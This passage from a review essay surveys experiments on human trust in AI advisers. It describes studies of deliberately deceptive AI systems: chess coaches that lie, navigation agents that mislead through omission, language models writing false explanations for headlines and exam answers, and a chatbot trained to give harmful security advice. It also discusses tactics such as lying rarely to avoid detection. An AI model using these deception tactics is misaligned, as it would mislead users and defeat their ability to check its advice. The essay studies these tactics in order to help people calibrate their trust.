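Charts that included the college showed only how much it had counted in each decision. To correct a bias that worked through colleges, participants also needed to know that the model favoured men and that some colleges stood in for gender, which the disclosures told them. A company that publishes such charts can truthfully say that gender appears nowhere in them, and most readers will not notice the bias.

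Explanations that highlight gender can make people more suspicious of an AI without helping them find its errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted words relevant to the job. They suspected gender bias, but their corrections were no more accurate.

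When the explanations seemed relevant to the task, people relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypical errors, such as taking a female professor for a schoolteacher. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are not a reliable way to make decisions fairer. People seem to judge the whole system by the words shown in the explanations and then raise or lower their trust in all its decisions, but correcting a bias requires them to overrule particular ones.

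A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. They built the cases from real criminal records, attributing each record in turn to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so any difference in treatment had to come from the decision-maker. Each person judged some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a display of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group.

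With the display, participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. The display's figures came from a random number generator and could not have helped anyone identify which recommendations to overrule, so any benefit from the display probably came from reminding people that bias was possible. This would also explain why bias by sex fell although the display was only about ethnicity. Decisions were only marginally fairer with the display than with the recommendations alone, so much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had systematically balanced.

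This result complicates the case for basing users' trust on evidence, because a made-up warning may have made decisions slightly fairer, while accurate charts in the loan experiment made them less fair. But a warning that works only as a reminder may lose its effect as users get used to it, and if users discover that its figures are random, they will have good reason to ignore real ones.

### When admitting the truth lowers trust

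Openness can reveal something that people hold against the person or system, though policymakers often expect it to increase trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 12 of which treated transparency as key to fostering trust.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not. The loss of trust was greater when someone else exposed them. These experiments measured trust in the person using AI, not in the AI, but they show why people may stay silent. Suppose that admitting the use of AI lowers trust in someone by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 20. Someone who cares only about trust then does better on average by hiding their use of AI if the chance of exposure is below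 50%.

Bots can face a similar penalty. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment in which two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Both do best in the long run by cooperating, but each can gain points in the short term by betraying the other. At least 150 people each played 50 rounds against a bot posing as a human, and at least 150 others each played 50 rounds against the bot when it was identified as a bot.

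The bot was better than real people at getting its partners to cooperate when they took it for a human. When they knew what it was, it got less cooperation than a human did, although its strategy would have benefited both players. The researchers had hoped that people would overcome their distrust as they played, but Talal Rahwan, a senior author on the study, said that people "just stuck to their prejudice". Telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human also had no effect.

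People did overcome it in a later experiment. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran two studies with 675 people in total. In each round, a player called the selector could keep ten points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the amount and returned an amount they had chosen in advance. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the replies. In mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o.

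The bots returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, compared with about 11 for human candidates in the same groups. Their messages were also about two and a half times as long, so an attentive selector could have learned to recognise them. But in the first study, where nobody knew there were bots, selectors chose human candidates 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. They made a less profitable choice than they could have in 43% of cases, compared with 32% in groups made up entirely of people.

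Selectors underestimated what bots would return by 5.4 points on average. At first they judged human candidates accurately, but by the last round they overestimated them by 4 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had credited people with the bots' generosity. Concealment therefore misled selectors about both humans and bots, and less generous people benefited.

In the second study, everyone was told that some candidates could be bots, and half the groups were shown which ones were. With these labels, selectors chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds, a bias the researchers call a "machine penalty", but 42% of the time in the last five of the ten rounds. They fell short of the best possible payoff by 2.7 points on average, compared with 3.9 in the groups without labels. By the final round, they expected the bots to return 18.2 points and the humans 13.4. They still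 slightly underestimated the bots, and the labels did not significantly reduce their overestimation of the humans.

The labels may have helped in this game because selectors saw, after each round, how much each candidate had decided to return. They could learn that bots were generous without choosing one. In the cooperation game, someone who always betrays a bot never finds out how it would respond to lasting cooperation, so their initial distrust can persist. Most everyday choices are more like the cooperation game. For example, a patient who refuses to use HealthChecker will not usually learn how accurate its diagnosis would have been.

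A robot that explains itself can also keep people's trust. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a virtual robot on a simulated military mission to collect supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. On the actual mission, it suddenly took a different route. For half the participants it did so silently, while the others heard regular updates, including one saying it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

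Straight after the change of route, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had not. Trust had stayed stable in the group that heard the explanation and fallen in the other. The updates improved ratings of the robot's ability and integrity but had no significant effect on its perceived benevolence. They also did not increase participants' reported workload.

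The robot's change of plan succeeded for half the participants in each group. For the rest, the riverbed was full of quicksand and the mission failed. A failure lowered trust, but the explanation preserved about as much trust when the robot was wrong as when it was right. Before they reached the river, participants had no way to check whether it had dried up, and the explanation gave them the same reason to expect a good outcome in both cases. Regular updates may also have contributed, since the silent robot gave none.

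These studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of disclosure. Participants in the robot study could see that the plan had changed, so without an explanation they had to guess why. An explanation removed that doubt without revealing a new fault. People who saw the label "bot" learned something unwelcome that they might not otherwise have found out. A developer therefore has more to gain from explaining a problem that users have already noticed than from revealing one they have not.

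### What a free claim is worth

The value of a claim as evidence depends on whether the makers of bad systems can make it too. Suppose half of all diagnostic apps are good and half are bad, and Eric has no other information about them. Before he sees any signal, the chance that an app is good is 50%. After he sees one, the chance becomes:

P(good | signal) = (good share × P(signal | good)) ÷ (good share × P(signal | good) + bad share × P(signal | bad))

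Suppose half of all apps are good. If any developer can write "our app is honest and reliable", good and bad apps will both carry the claim, and the chance that an app carrying it is good stays at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. Now suppose an independent body tests the apps, and good ones pass 90% of the time while bad ones pass 10%. A pass raises the chance that an app is good to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, and a failure lowers it to 10%.

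The test loses much of its value if developers can repeat it and publish only a passing result. This table assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Signal | Good apps that show it | Bad apps that show it | Chance that the app is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free claim | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Pass in one attempt | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Pass in up to three attempts | 99.9% | 27.1% | 78.7% |
| Pass in up to ten attempts | Almost 100% | 65.1% | 60.6% |

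Admissions of weakness are also unreliable evidence of quality, because the maker of a bad system can copy them. The maker may have a reason to do so, since Mehrotra and Centeio Jorge's results suggest that warnings about bias can make people trust a system more. "I think it is important to be honest" is just as easy to copy. A statement that no Indian annotators labelled the curry is more useful, because someone with access to the records could check it and a false one could embarrass the developer.

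Candour can also lose a developer users. Yin and colleagues' experiments suggest that if one company truthfully states an accuracy of 80% and its competitor falsely states 95%, people will follow the competitor's system more readily, at least at first. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to return to a search engine that expressed doubt in the first person. An honest developer can recover these losses only if users, or someone acting for them, find out which claims are false.

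### Trusting or checking

Users will not check an AI system if doing so takes too much time and effort. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary model to examine how this affects developers. Simulated users and developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, for which they may be penalised. Users deal with a developer over many rounds. They can always use its system, never use it, or check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe.

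Two further strategies change with experience. Some users check every round until they have seen several safe ones in a row, then check only occasionally. Others stay away after several unsafe rounds and seldom check whether the developer has improved. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often. This behavioural definition makes trust easy to measure, but a user who stops checking out of exhaustion would also count as trusting.

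The table applies the paper's formulas to values from its simulations. Users gain 4 points a round from a safe system and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. Developers gain 4 points when someone uses their system, lose 0.5 if they make it safe and face a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. Users lose k points for each check. The figures are averages over ten rounds. Occasional checkers check a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

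| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Developer's payoff, safe system | Developer's payoff, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Check every round | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Check occasionally once satisfied | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

An unsafe system earns its developer more than a safe one if everyone always uses it (3.9 compared with 3.5), but almost nothing if everyone checks, because users leave after the first round. With these values, and if all users start by using the system, safe development earns more once about 12% of them check, so a few checkers can protect the rest.

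Checking is hard to sustain because only the users who check lose points by it, while everyone shares the benefit. When all systems are safe, people who never check do best, so others copy them and the number of checkers falls. Developers can then profit from unsafe systems again. By the paper's formulas, if users lose 0.1 points per check, occasional checking does better than blind use when more than about 7% of developers are unsafe. If they lose 0.5 points, more than half of developers have to be unsafe. Above 0.72 points, which is less than a fifth of what a safe system is worth, occasional checking never does better than blind use.

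In the simulations, developers soon all made safe systems when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, users and developers went through cycles in which trust grew, developers exploited it, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, most users trusted blindly at first, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

Mathematical analysis of the model gives three simple long-run outcomes. In the first, developers make unsafe systems and nobody uses them. In the second, people widely use unsafe systems, which can last if the systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety. In the third, people widely use safe systems, which is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In the example, a penalty above 0.5 would make safe development more profitable even if users never checked.

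Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned from their own experience instead of copying others. These developers kept making safe systems at higher checking costs. The learners sometimes tried a strategy at random, so some users always continued to check. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers made safe systems when learners tried random strategies in 10% of rounds, but very few did when learners tried them in 1% of rounds.

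All users are alike in the model, although a doctor can check a diagnosis far more easily than Eric, who would have to spend an afternoon at a clinic. An auditor who tests the app once for thousands of patients spares each of them most of that effort, provided they can believe the auditor. In the model, a check also always reveals whether a system is safe. If a developer can make an unsafe system look safe when someone checks it, users make the effort to check and still don't learn that it is unsafe.

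## Experiments with advisers that deceive

A developer who makes an unsafe system look safe profits only if users fail to notice. Apart from a few cases, such as Schneider and colleagues' altered explanations, the bad advice in the experiments so far came from honest errors or from researchers choosing at random which answers would be wrong. A deceptive system, by contrast, is built or instructed to give users false beliefs that serve someone else's ends. Suppose a chain of private clinics pays HealthChecker's maker for each patient the app sends. An honest app might overestimate or underestimate the seriousness of Eric's chest pain, but the deceptive app would send him to a clinic even with good evidence that he had only strained a muscle, and would give whatever reason was most likely to make him go.

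### Chess coaches

Chess lets researchers compare how far people follow an adviser with how good its advice is, because a computer can establish the quality of moves that an ordinary player often can't judge. Banovic, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*, gave players two computer coaches, a competent one and an incompetent one that exaggerated its skill. They measured trust by whose moves people followed, which is strictly a measure of reliance. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, people deferred to the confident but untrustworthy coach even when they could also see the trustworthy coach's advice.

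These players had a better adviser available, unlike someone with a single adviser, who may follow it for lack of anything better. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, a model's stated accuracy influenced people much less once they saw its actual score. Chess players get less clear feedback, because a bad move may do no visible damage until much later and a weak player may not know which move lost the game.

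*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed building chess advisers that try to fool people into thinking they are benevolent. People who might one day build far more powerful AI could then practise dealing with untrustworthy machines. Some advisers would have a narrower aim than making the player lose, such as getting the player's queen captured. The paper also warns that developers who outsmart a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could handle a powerful one.

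Chess enthusiasts have tried a similar idea in two informal games of what they call deception chess, with people in place of the AI. A weak player faces a computer and gets advice from three stronger players. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which adviser is honest.

The first player won, helped by some poor moves from the computer. He mostly judged the suggested moves rather than the advisers, and avoided positions that looked risky even when most of the advisers recommended them. He felt he was playing better than he would have alone. But by the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed first. The liar also talked him out of a strong-looking queen move by making up a danger that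 the queen could get trapped. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved him from losing.

Suspicion also led the player to reject good advice. The honest adviser recommended a pawn move that would have led to a winning endgame, but the player refused because it looked like sabotage.

The second player was new to chess and lost. His decisive mistake was capturing a rook with his knight, which let the computer take his queen. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder, but one of the liars recommended it and time was running out. Afterwards the player said he was sure the adviser who recommended it was lying, although he may have decided this only after losing the queen.

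Two games are too few to generalize from, and the second player was also confused about chess notation, but the games suggest why a gap in skill helps a deceiver. The first player could follow the arguments well enough to compare moves. In the second game, the advisers had to fall back on general principles, and the honest adviser's principles sounded no better than the liars'. In the framework of Vasconcelos and colleagues, checking took little enough effort for the first player but too much for the second. Neither player could learn much about an adviser's honesty from good advice, because a liar waiting for the right moment also gives good advice, just as the maker of a bad app can copy a claim of honesty that is free to make.

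### Routes that suit someone else

Social scientists have found that people prefer a few selected reasons to a complete account, want to know why one option is better than another, take little interest in statistics and expect explanations to be conversational. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that these findings are also useful to anyone who wants to deceive. Its hypothetical example is a shop owner who pays to have a navigation system send drivers past the shop, even if they would prefer another route.

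Fifty people recruited online saw maps with several routes between two points, each marked only with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent's recommendation and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, and the agents gave no genuine reason for choosing it. At the end, participants could pick one agent to install in their car, or none.

| Agent | What it displayed | How often people switched to its route | Chose to install it |
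|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, truthful discussion of distance, terrain, traffic signals and so on | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the participant's good taste | 18% | 4% |
| Plain table | The same kind of bad recommendation, with the routes ranked by speed | 10.7% | Not reported |

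The exhaustive agent deceived people without writing anything false. Its text was so long and general that participants could easily miss that it contained no reason to prefer the recommended route. The contrastive agent relied on omission. If three routes take 15, 20 and 25 minutes, an agent promoting the second can truthfully say that it is five minutes faster than the third, without mentioning that the first is faster than both.

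Masters and colleagues report that 88% of participants switched routes at least once. This figure largely follows from the separate rates in the table. Someone who saw each of the first four agents only once, and switched at those rates, would switch at least once about 77% of the time.

The plain-table agent followed guidelines the researchers had drawn from their results, such as presenting only relevant information and helping people make their own comparisons, but it still recommended a route that served its own interests. Its low success rate suggests that the exhaustive and contrastive agents got most of their influence from their explanations. But the table also made the faster routes easy to see, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of removing the explanation from the benefit of adding the ranking. Some people may also change their minds simply because someone asks them twice.

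The statistical and sociable agents did only slightly better than the table. So knowing what people like in an explanation was less useful to a deceiver than argued, at least when the friendly tone consisted of lines such as "Choosing the Red Route is a testament to your discerning taste".

Participants could reject the bad routes without expertise, because the map showed the travel times. Yet 78% chose to install one of the two agents that had misled people most often. Participants also lost nothing by switching to a slower route, since nobody had to drive it. A participant who thought a slower route might have smoother traffic could follow the advice out of curiosity.

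### False labels and false arguments

Masters and colleagues designed their agents by hand, but a language model can easily write a separate argument for every false claim. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments on 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 statements from news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

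Roughly half the participants saw only the label. The others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", regardless of the facts. The researchers used software to select the most relevant explanations and checked them by hand, so the deceptive explanations in the experiment were better than GPT-3's average. The table gives estimates of how much wrong feedback changed belief, in points on the five-point scale.

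| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional change when an explanation supported the label | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the deception more effective, but most of the change came from the label alone. Participants gave considerable weight to an AI that wrote only "This is false". Sergeeva and colleagues found similar results with health claims.

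*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, including a second group who rated trivia statements. The 2025 version counts only the 589 people who rated headlines and their 11,780 ratings, but the estimates are the same in both versions. The trivia set may contain mistakes. The earlier version's example treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

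Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. But honest explanations may simply have had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it doesn't establish that false arguments are more convincing than true ones when both have equal room to change ratings.

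Being reflective did not clearly protect participants from deceptive feedback. The researchers measured reflectiveness with three puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and scores did not significantly change the feedback's effect, with or without an explanation. Three puzzles are a crude measure, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. False labels without explanations had more influence on people who trusted AI, but trust did not significantly increase the additional effect of the explanations.

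People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when a deceptive explanation supported it. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

The logic of an explanation did matter. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the label is correct. Suppose a headline claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, and an AI labels it true. The explanation "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source" would be valid, although it is false. "Making vaccines involves freeze-drying, which produces emissions" would be invalid, because it could be true even if the headline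 were false.

Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Perhaps it takes less to make people doubt a claim than to make them accept one. Readers can sometimes notice a flaw in an argument, such as a contradiction, without knowing the subject, but this doesn't help them when a deceiver argues validly from a false premise.

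### Harder questions and a newer model

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model than GPT-3, to write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

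| | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4.75 | 4.38 |
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Rating based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |

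Fan and colleagues conclude that people trust misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones. They base this on the second row, which covers the roughly 65% of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. This leaves out most ratings from people who knew enough to recognise a wrong answer, because they would usually name their own knowledge as the reason. The first row is a fairer test and shows a larger difference, though still only 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

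The results behind this average varied widely by question. Participants rated wrong answers much lower than right ones on easy questions, but trusted the wrong answers slightly more on hard questions. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones on medical questions. A deceptive app is therefore most likely to succeed on the questions for which people most need help.

The researchers varied four features of the explanations: the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the use of visual emphasis. They conclude that the most dangerous explanations imitate an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Their results support the claim about citations better than the claim about tone. In their ranking of combinations, citations and statistics appear in four of the ten most persuasive and none of the ten least persuasive, while a neutral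 tone appears in six of the ten in both groups. In separate comparisons by subject, however, neutral explanations tended to score higher than flattering or emotional ones, which is consistent with the failure of the sociable route agent.

There were 126 possible combinations, so each received only about 50 ratings of wrong answers if the researchers distributed them evenly. Chance therefore probably had a large effect on how the combinations ranked.

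Fan and colleagues also describe less educated people as more vulnerable, but trust in wrong answers was 4.37 among people whose education ended with high school and 4.31 among those with doctoral or professional degrees. The groups differed more in their trust in right answers, which averaged 4.63 and 4.87 respectively. More education seems to have helped people recognise good answers more than it helped them reject bad ones.

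Over the 40 questions, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. Participants also rated their trust in AI generally before and after the study. About 62% gave the same rating both times, around 24% trusted AI less afterwards, and 14% trusted it more.

Fan and colleagues report that trust fell much further after several detected deceptions in a row, to nearly 2 after ten. But they counted a deception as detected whenever someone rated their trust in a wrong answer at 3 or less. People who gave low ratings to everything would therefore have produced most of the long runs. The decline may reflect differences between people more than any effect of repeated deception on one person.

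These participants rated answers but did not have to act on them.

### Following advice without trusting it

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed 15 people, none of them security professionals, setting up a Windows computer with advice from a chatbot. They asked participants to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up for working at home. Participants had to choose a password and set up the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock. The researchers presented this as a test of the chatbot's usefulness.

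The chatbot gave generally sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice and justify it. If someone asked about passwords, for example, it recommended using three or four characters and claimed that modern practice no longer required long passwords. The order of the tasks varied, so different people received bad advice on different subjects.

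Eight people followed all the bad advice they received, four followed some of it and three followed none. These figures imply that people followed bad advice in 20 of the 30 tasks, but Lit and colleagues give a total of 16 elsewhere. The difference may come from tasks that participants did not consider finished.

The researchers classified responses as trust or distrust, mainly using a five-point rating. They did not classify every task, so the totals for the harmful chatbot add up to 28.

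| Harmful advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Open two network ports in the firewall | 3 | 3 |
| Choose a short password, such as a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Leave the disk unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Disable the screen lock or set a very long delay | 1 | 5 |

People were most suspicious when they could work out the danger for themselves, such as a stranger using an unlocked laptop. The advice to run a second antivirus program came with a sensible-sounding argument, that it might catch what the first had missed, and one participant called the advice "a smart move". Participants needed specialist knowledge to see that the programs could interfere with each other. Similarly, in Fan and colleagues' results, people recognised wrong answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

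Distrust did not always stop people from following the advice. Four participants rated their trust very low and still completed the task. One had no experience with firewalls, so they followed the chatbot's instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, but opened the ports it recommended. A third complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made from the names of a friend and a pet.

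These people would have counted as sceptics in a survey, but their computers were as insecure as those of the people who trusted the chatbot. Lit and colleagues suggest that people rely on an expert voice when they don't understand a subject. The participants also had no internet access, so they could not do the searches that protected people without AI in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

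The written instructions probably contributed too. They told participants to create a password or configure the firewall "based on the advice of" the chatbot, and one participant wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it". People who obey an instruction in a laboratory, on a computer that isn't theirs, might not do the same at home. But employees whose company supplies a chatbot are under similar pressure, so the result may apply better to workplaces than to private use.

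Participants' trust also rose when the chatbot correctly told them where to find a Windows setting, and fell when a button wasn't where it had said. The harmful version could still give accurate directions because the researchers had included them in its training. A participant who asked how to disable the screen lock and found the setting at once had evidence that the chatbot was competent with Windows, but not that disabling the lock was wise. A deceiver can easily use this kind of accuracy because it doesn't interfere with the harmful advice.

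With 15 participants, the study can show that people sometimes follow advice they distrust, but not how often. The harmful advice always came last, so tiredness may have affected the ratings. The supposedly good chatbot also made mistakes. It told some people that they could use two antivirus programs if only one scanned continuously, and suggested that others let up to 45 minutes pass before their screens locked. Five people distrusted its screen-lock advice and three trusted it, so some of the distrust of the harmful version may have been about the subject rather than the deception.

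### Stakes, time and feedback

Researchers can't ethically let a deceptive system cause serious harm, so the participants in these experiments had little to lose. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people check more when the stakes are higher, so the experiments may overstate how easily a deceiver succeeds when money or health is at risk. But this applies only if people can check. In the second chess game, the player cared about winning and the honest adviser told him about the blunder before he made it, but he still couldn't judge which adviser was right.

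The tasks also weren't the participants' own. They chose routes between places they would never visit and configured a laptop for a fictional employer. A driver on familiar roads would notice a detour past a particular shop, and an employee could ask a colleague about the firewall. But people usually ask for advice about things they don't know well, when they have less familiarity to rely on.

Most sessions were short. The route experiment took about 20 minutes on average, and Fan and colleagues' took about 45. This gave participants little time to notice a pattern in the bad advice and deceivers little time to earn trust. After two and a half hours, the liar in the first chess game had won the player's trust but was still waiting for an opportunity to use it. None of the experiments with AI followed people for weeks, though a commercial adviser might behave well for that long before it began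 to mislead.

In the experiments with headlines, exam questions and the laptop, people did not learn during the task whether the advice had been right. Feedback would probably have exposed some of the deception. Everyday users often get no feedback either, and may misread the feedback they do get. If the deceptive HealthChecker sends Eric to a clinic for a strained muscle, a doctor will tell him that his heart is fine. He will probably be relieved, and may think better of the app because it seemed careful.

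The language models in these studies, GPT-3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model could write false arguments with fewer gaps for readers to notice, but it could also be better at helping an honest user find those gaps. These experiments tested neither possibility.

Users also get many false answers that nobody intended. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12, and found that the most common kinds of misleading information were oversimplified and outdated answers. The paper calls this "banal" deception, but such answers are deception in the stricter sense only if someone wants users to believe them. The difference affects detection because a deceiver can choose when to lie, while outdated answers appear whether or not anyone gains from them.

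The experiments made deception unusually frequent. About half the feedback on headlines was false, as were three quarters of the exam answers and the advice on two of the five laptop tasks. Researchers need many false answers to measure their effect, but a deceiver who wants to keep users would lie much less often. Suppose an honest app is wrong in 5% of cases, and a deceptive one makes the same errors but also lies in another 1%. By the usual statistical standards, someone who learned the right answer every time would need roughly 3,100 cases to tell a 6% error rate from a 5% one, which would take Eric about a thousand years at three diagnoses a year.

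## Ways to make users' trust follow the evidence

Eric will never see the thousands of diagnoses he would need to catch an app that lies only rarely. But he could think harder about each answer, the app could present its answers differently, or someone with more time and access could test it for him. Researchers have mostly studied the first two approaches, and almost always with systems that made honest mistakes. We therefore have to judge how well a measure would hold up against deception mainly from how it works.

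### Answering before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, a technique known as cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions on people using AI. One made participants answer before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

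The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of meals. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked alone.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
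| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve results across all meals. Buçinca and colleagues do not report underreliance, but their averages suggest that it rose. The AI was wrong about three of every twelve meals, and overall scores were almost equal with and without forcing, so accuracy on the other nine meals must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%.

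These results pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the study can't show how much answering first helps by itself. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives a company that wants satisfied customers a reason to leave such designs out.

Answering first can also make experts ignore good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to use its advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

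Another form of forcing asks users questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out a plan. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though people found it more helpful. Combining both kinds of question brought no further benefit. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that questions from the AI, written explanations and confidence levels were among the most effective ways to reduce overreliance when the AI was wrong.

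A deceptive system can't influence an answer that the user gives before seeing its advice, but it can still change the user's mind afterwards. Participants in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment and Masters and colleagues' route experiment answered first, and deceptive advice still changed many of their answers. A first answer protects people who have good reasons for it, but Eric's would be little more than a guess. If the system also controls the questions, it can steer the questions away from what it is hiding.

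### Teaching users about themselves and the AI

People who overrate their own skill have little reason to take advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this overrating. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. They answered each question alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right.

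In the first set of questions, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, while those who judged their score accurately switched in 53%. The overestimators also got fewer questions right (45%, compared with 61%). Between the two sets, half the participants did a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes.

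The table shows results for people who had misjudged themselves and then took the tutorial. The first two rows cover only questions on which the person had disagreed with the AI and one of the two was right.

| | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 76% | 64% | 32% | 55% |
| Accepted wrong advice (overreliance) | 71% | 48% | 28% | 70% |
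| Correct final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |

People who had overrated themselves improved on all three measures, but no improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Those who had underrated themselves got significantly worse on all three. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial showed these people how good they were and left them feeling superior to the AI.

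Chance is a simpler explanation. Someone who gets lucky on six questions is likely to have underestimated their score, and someone who is unlucky is likely to have overestimated it. On the next six questions, both their scores will tend to move back towards the average, with or without a tutorial. Afterwards the two groups scored 55% and 51%, close to the average of 57% for all participants across both sets. Overall, participants who took the tutorial did not differ significantly in performance or reliance from those who did not. The tutorial may therefore have helped and harmed participants less than the table suggests.

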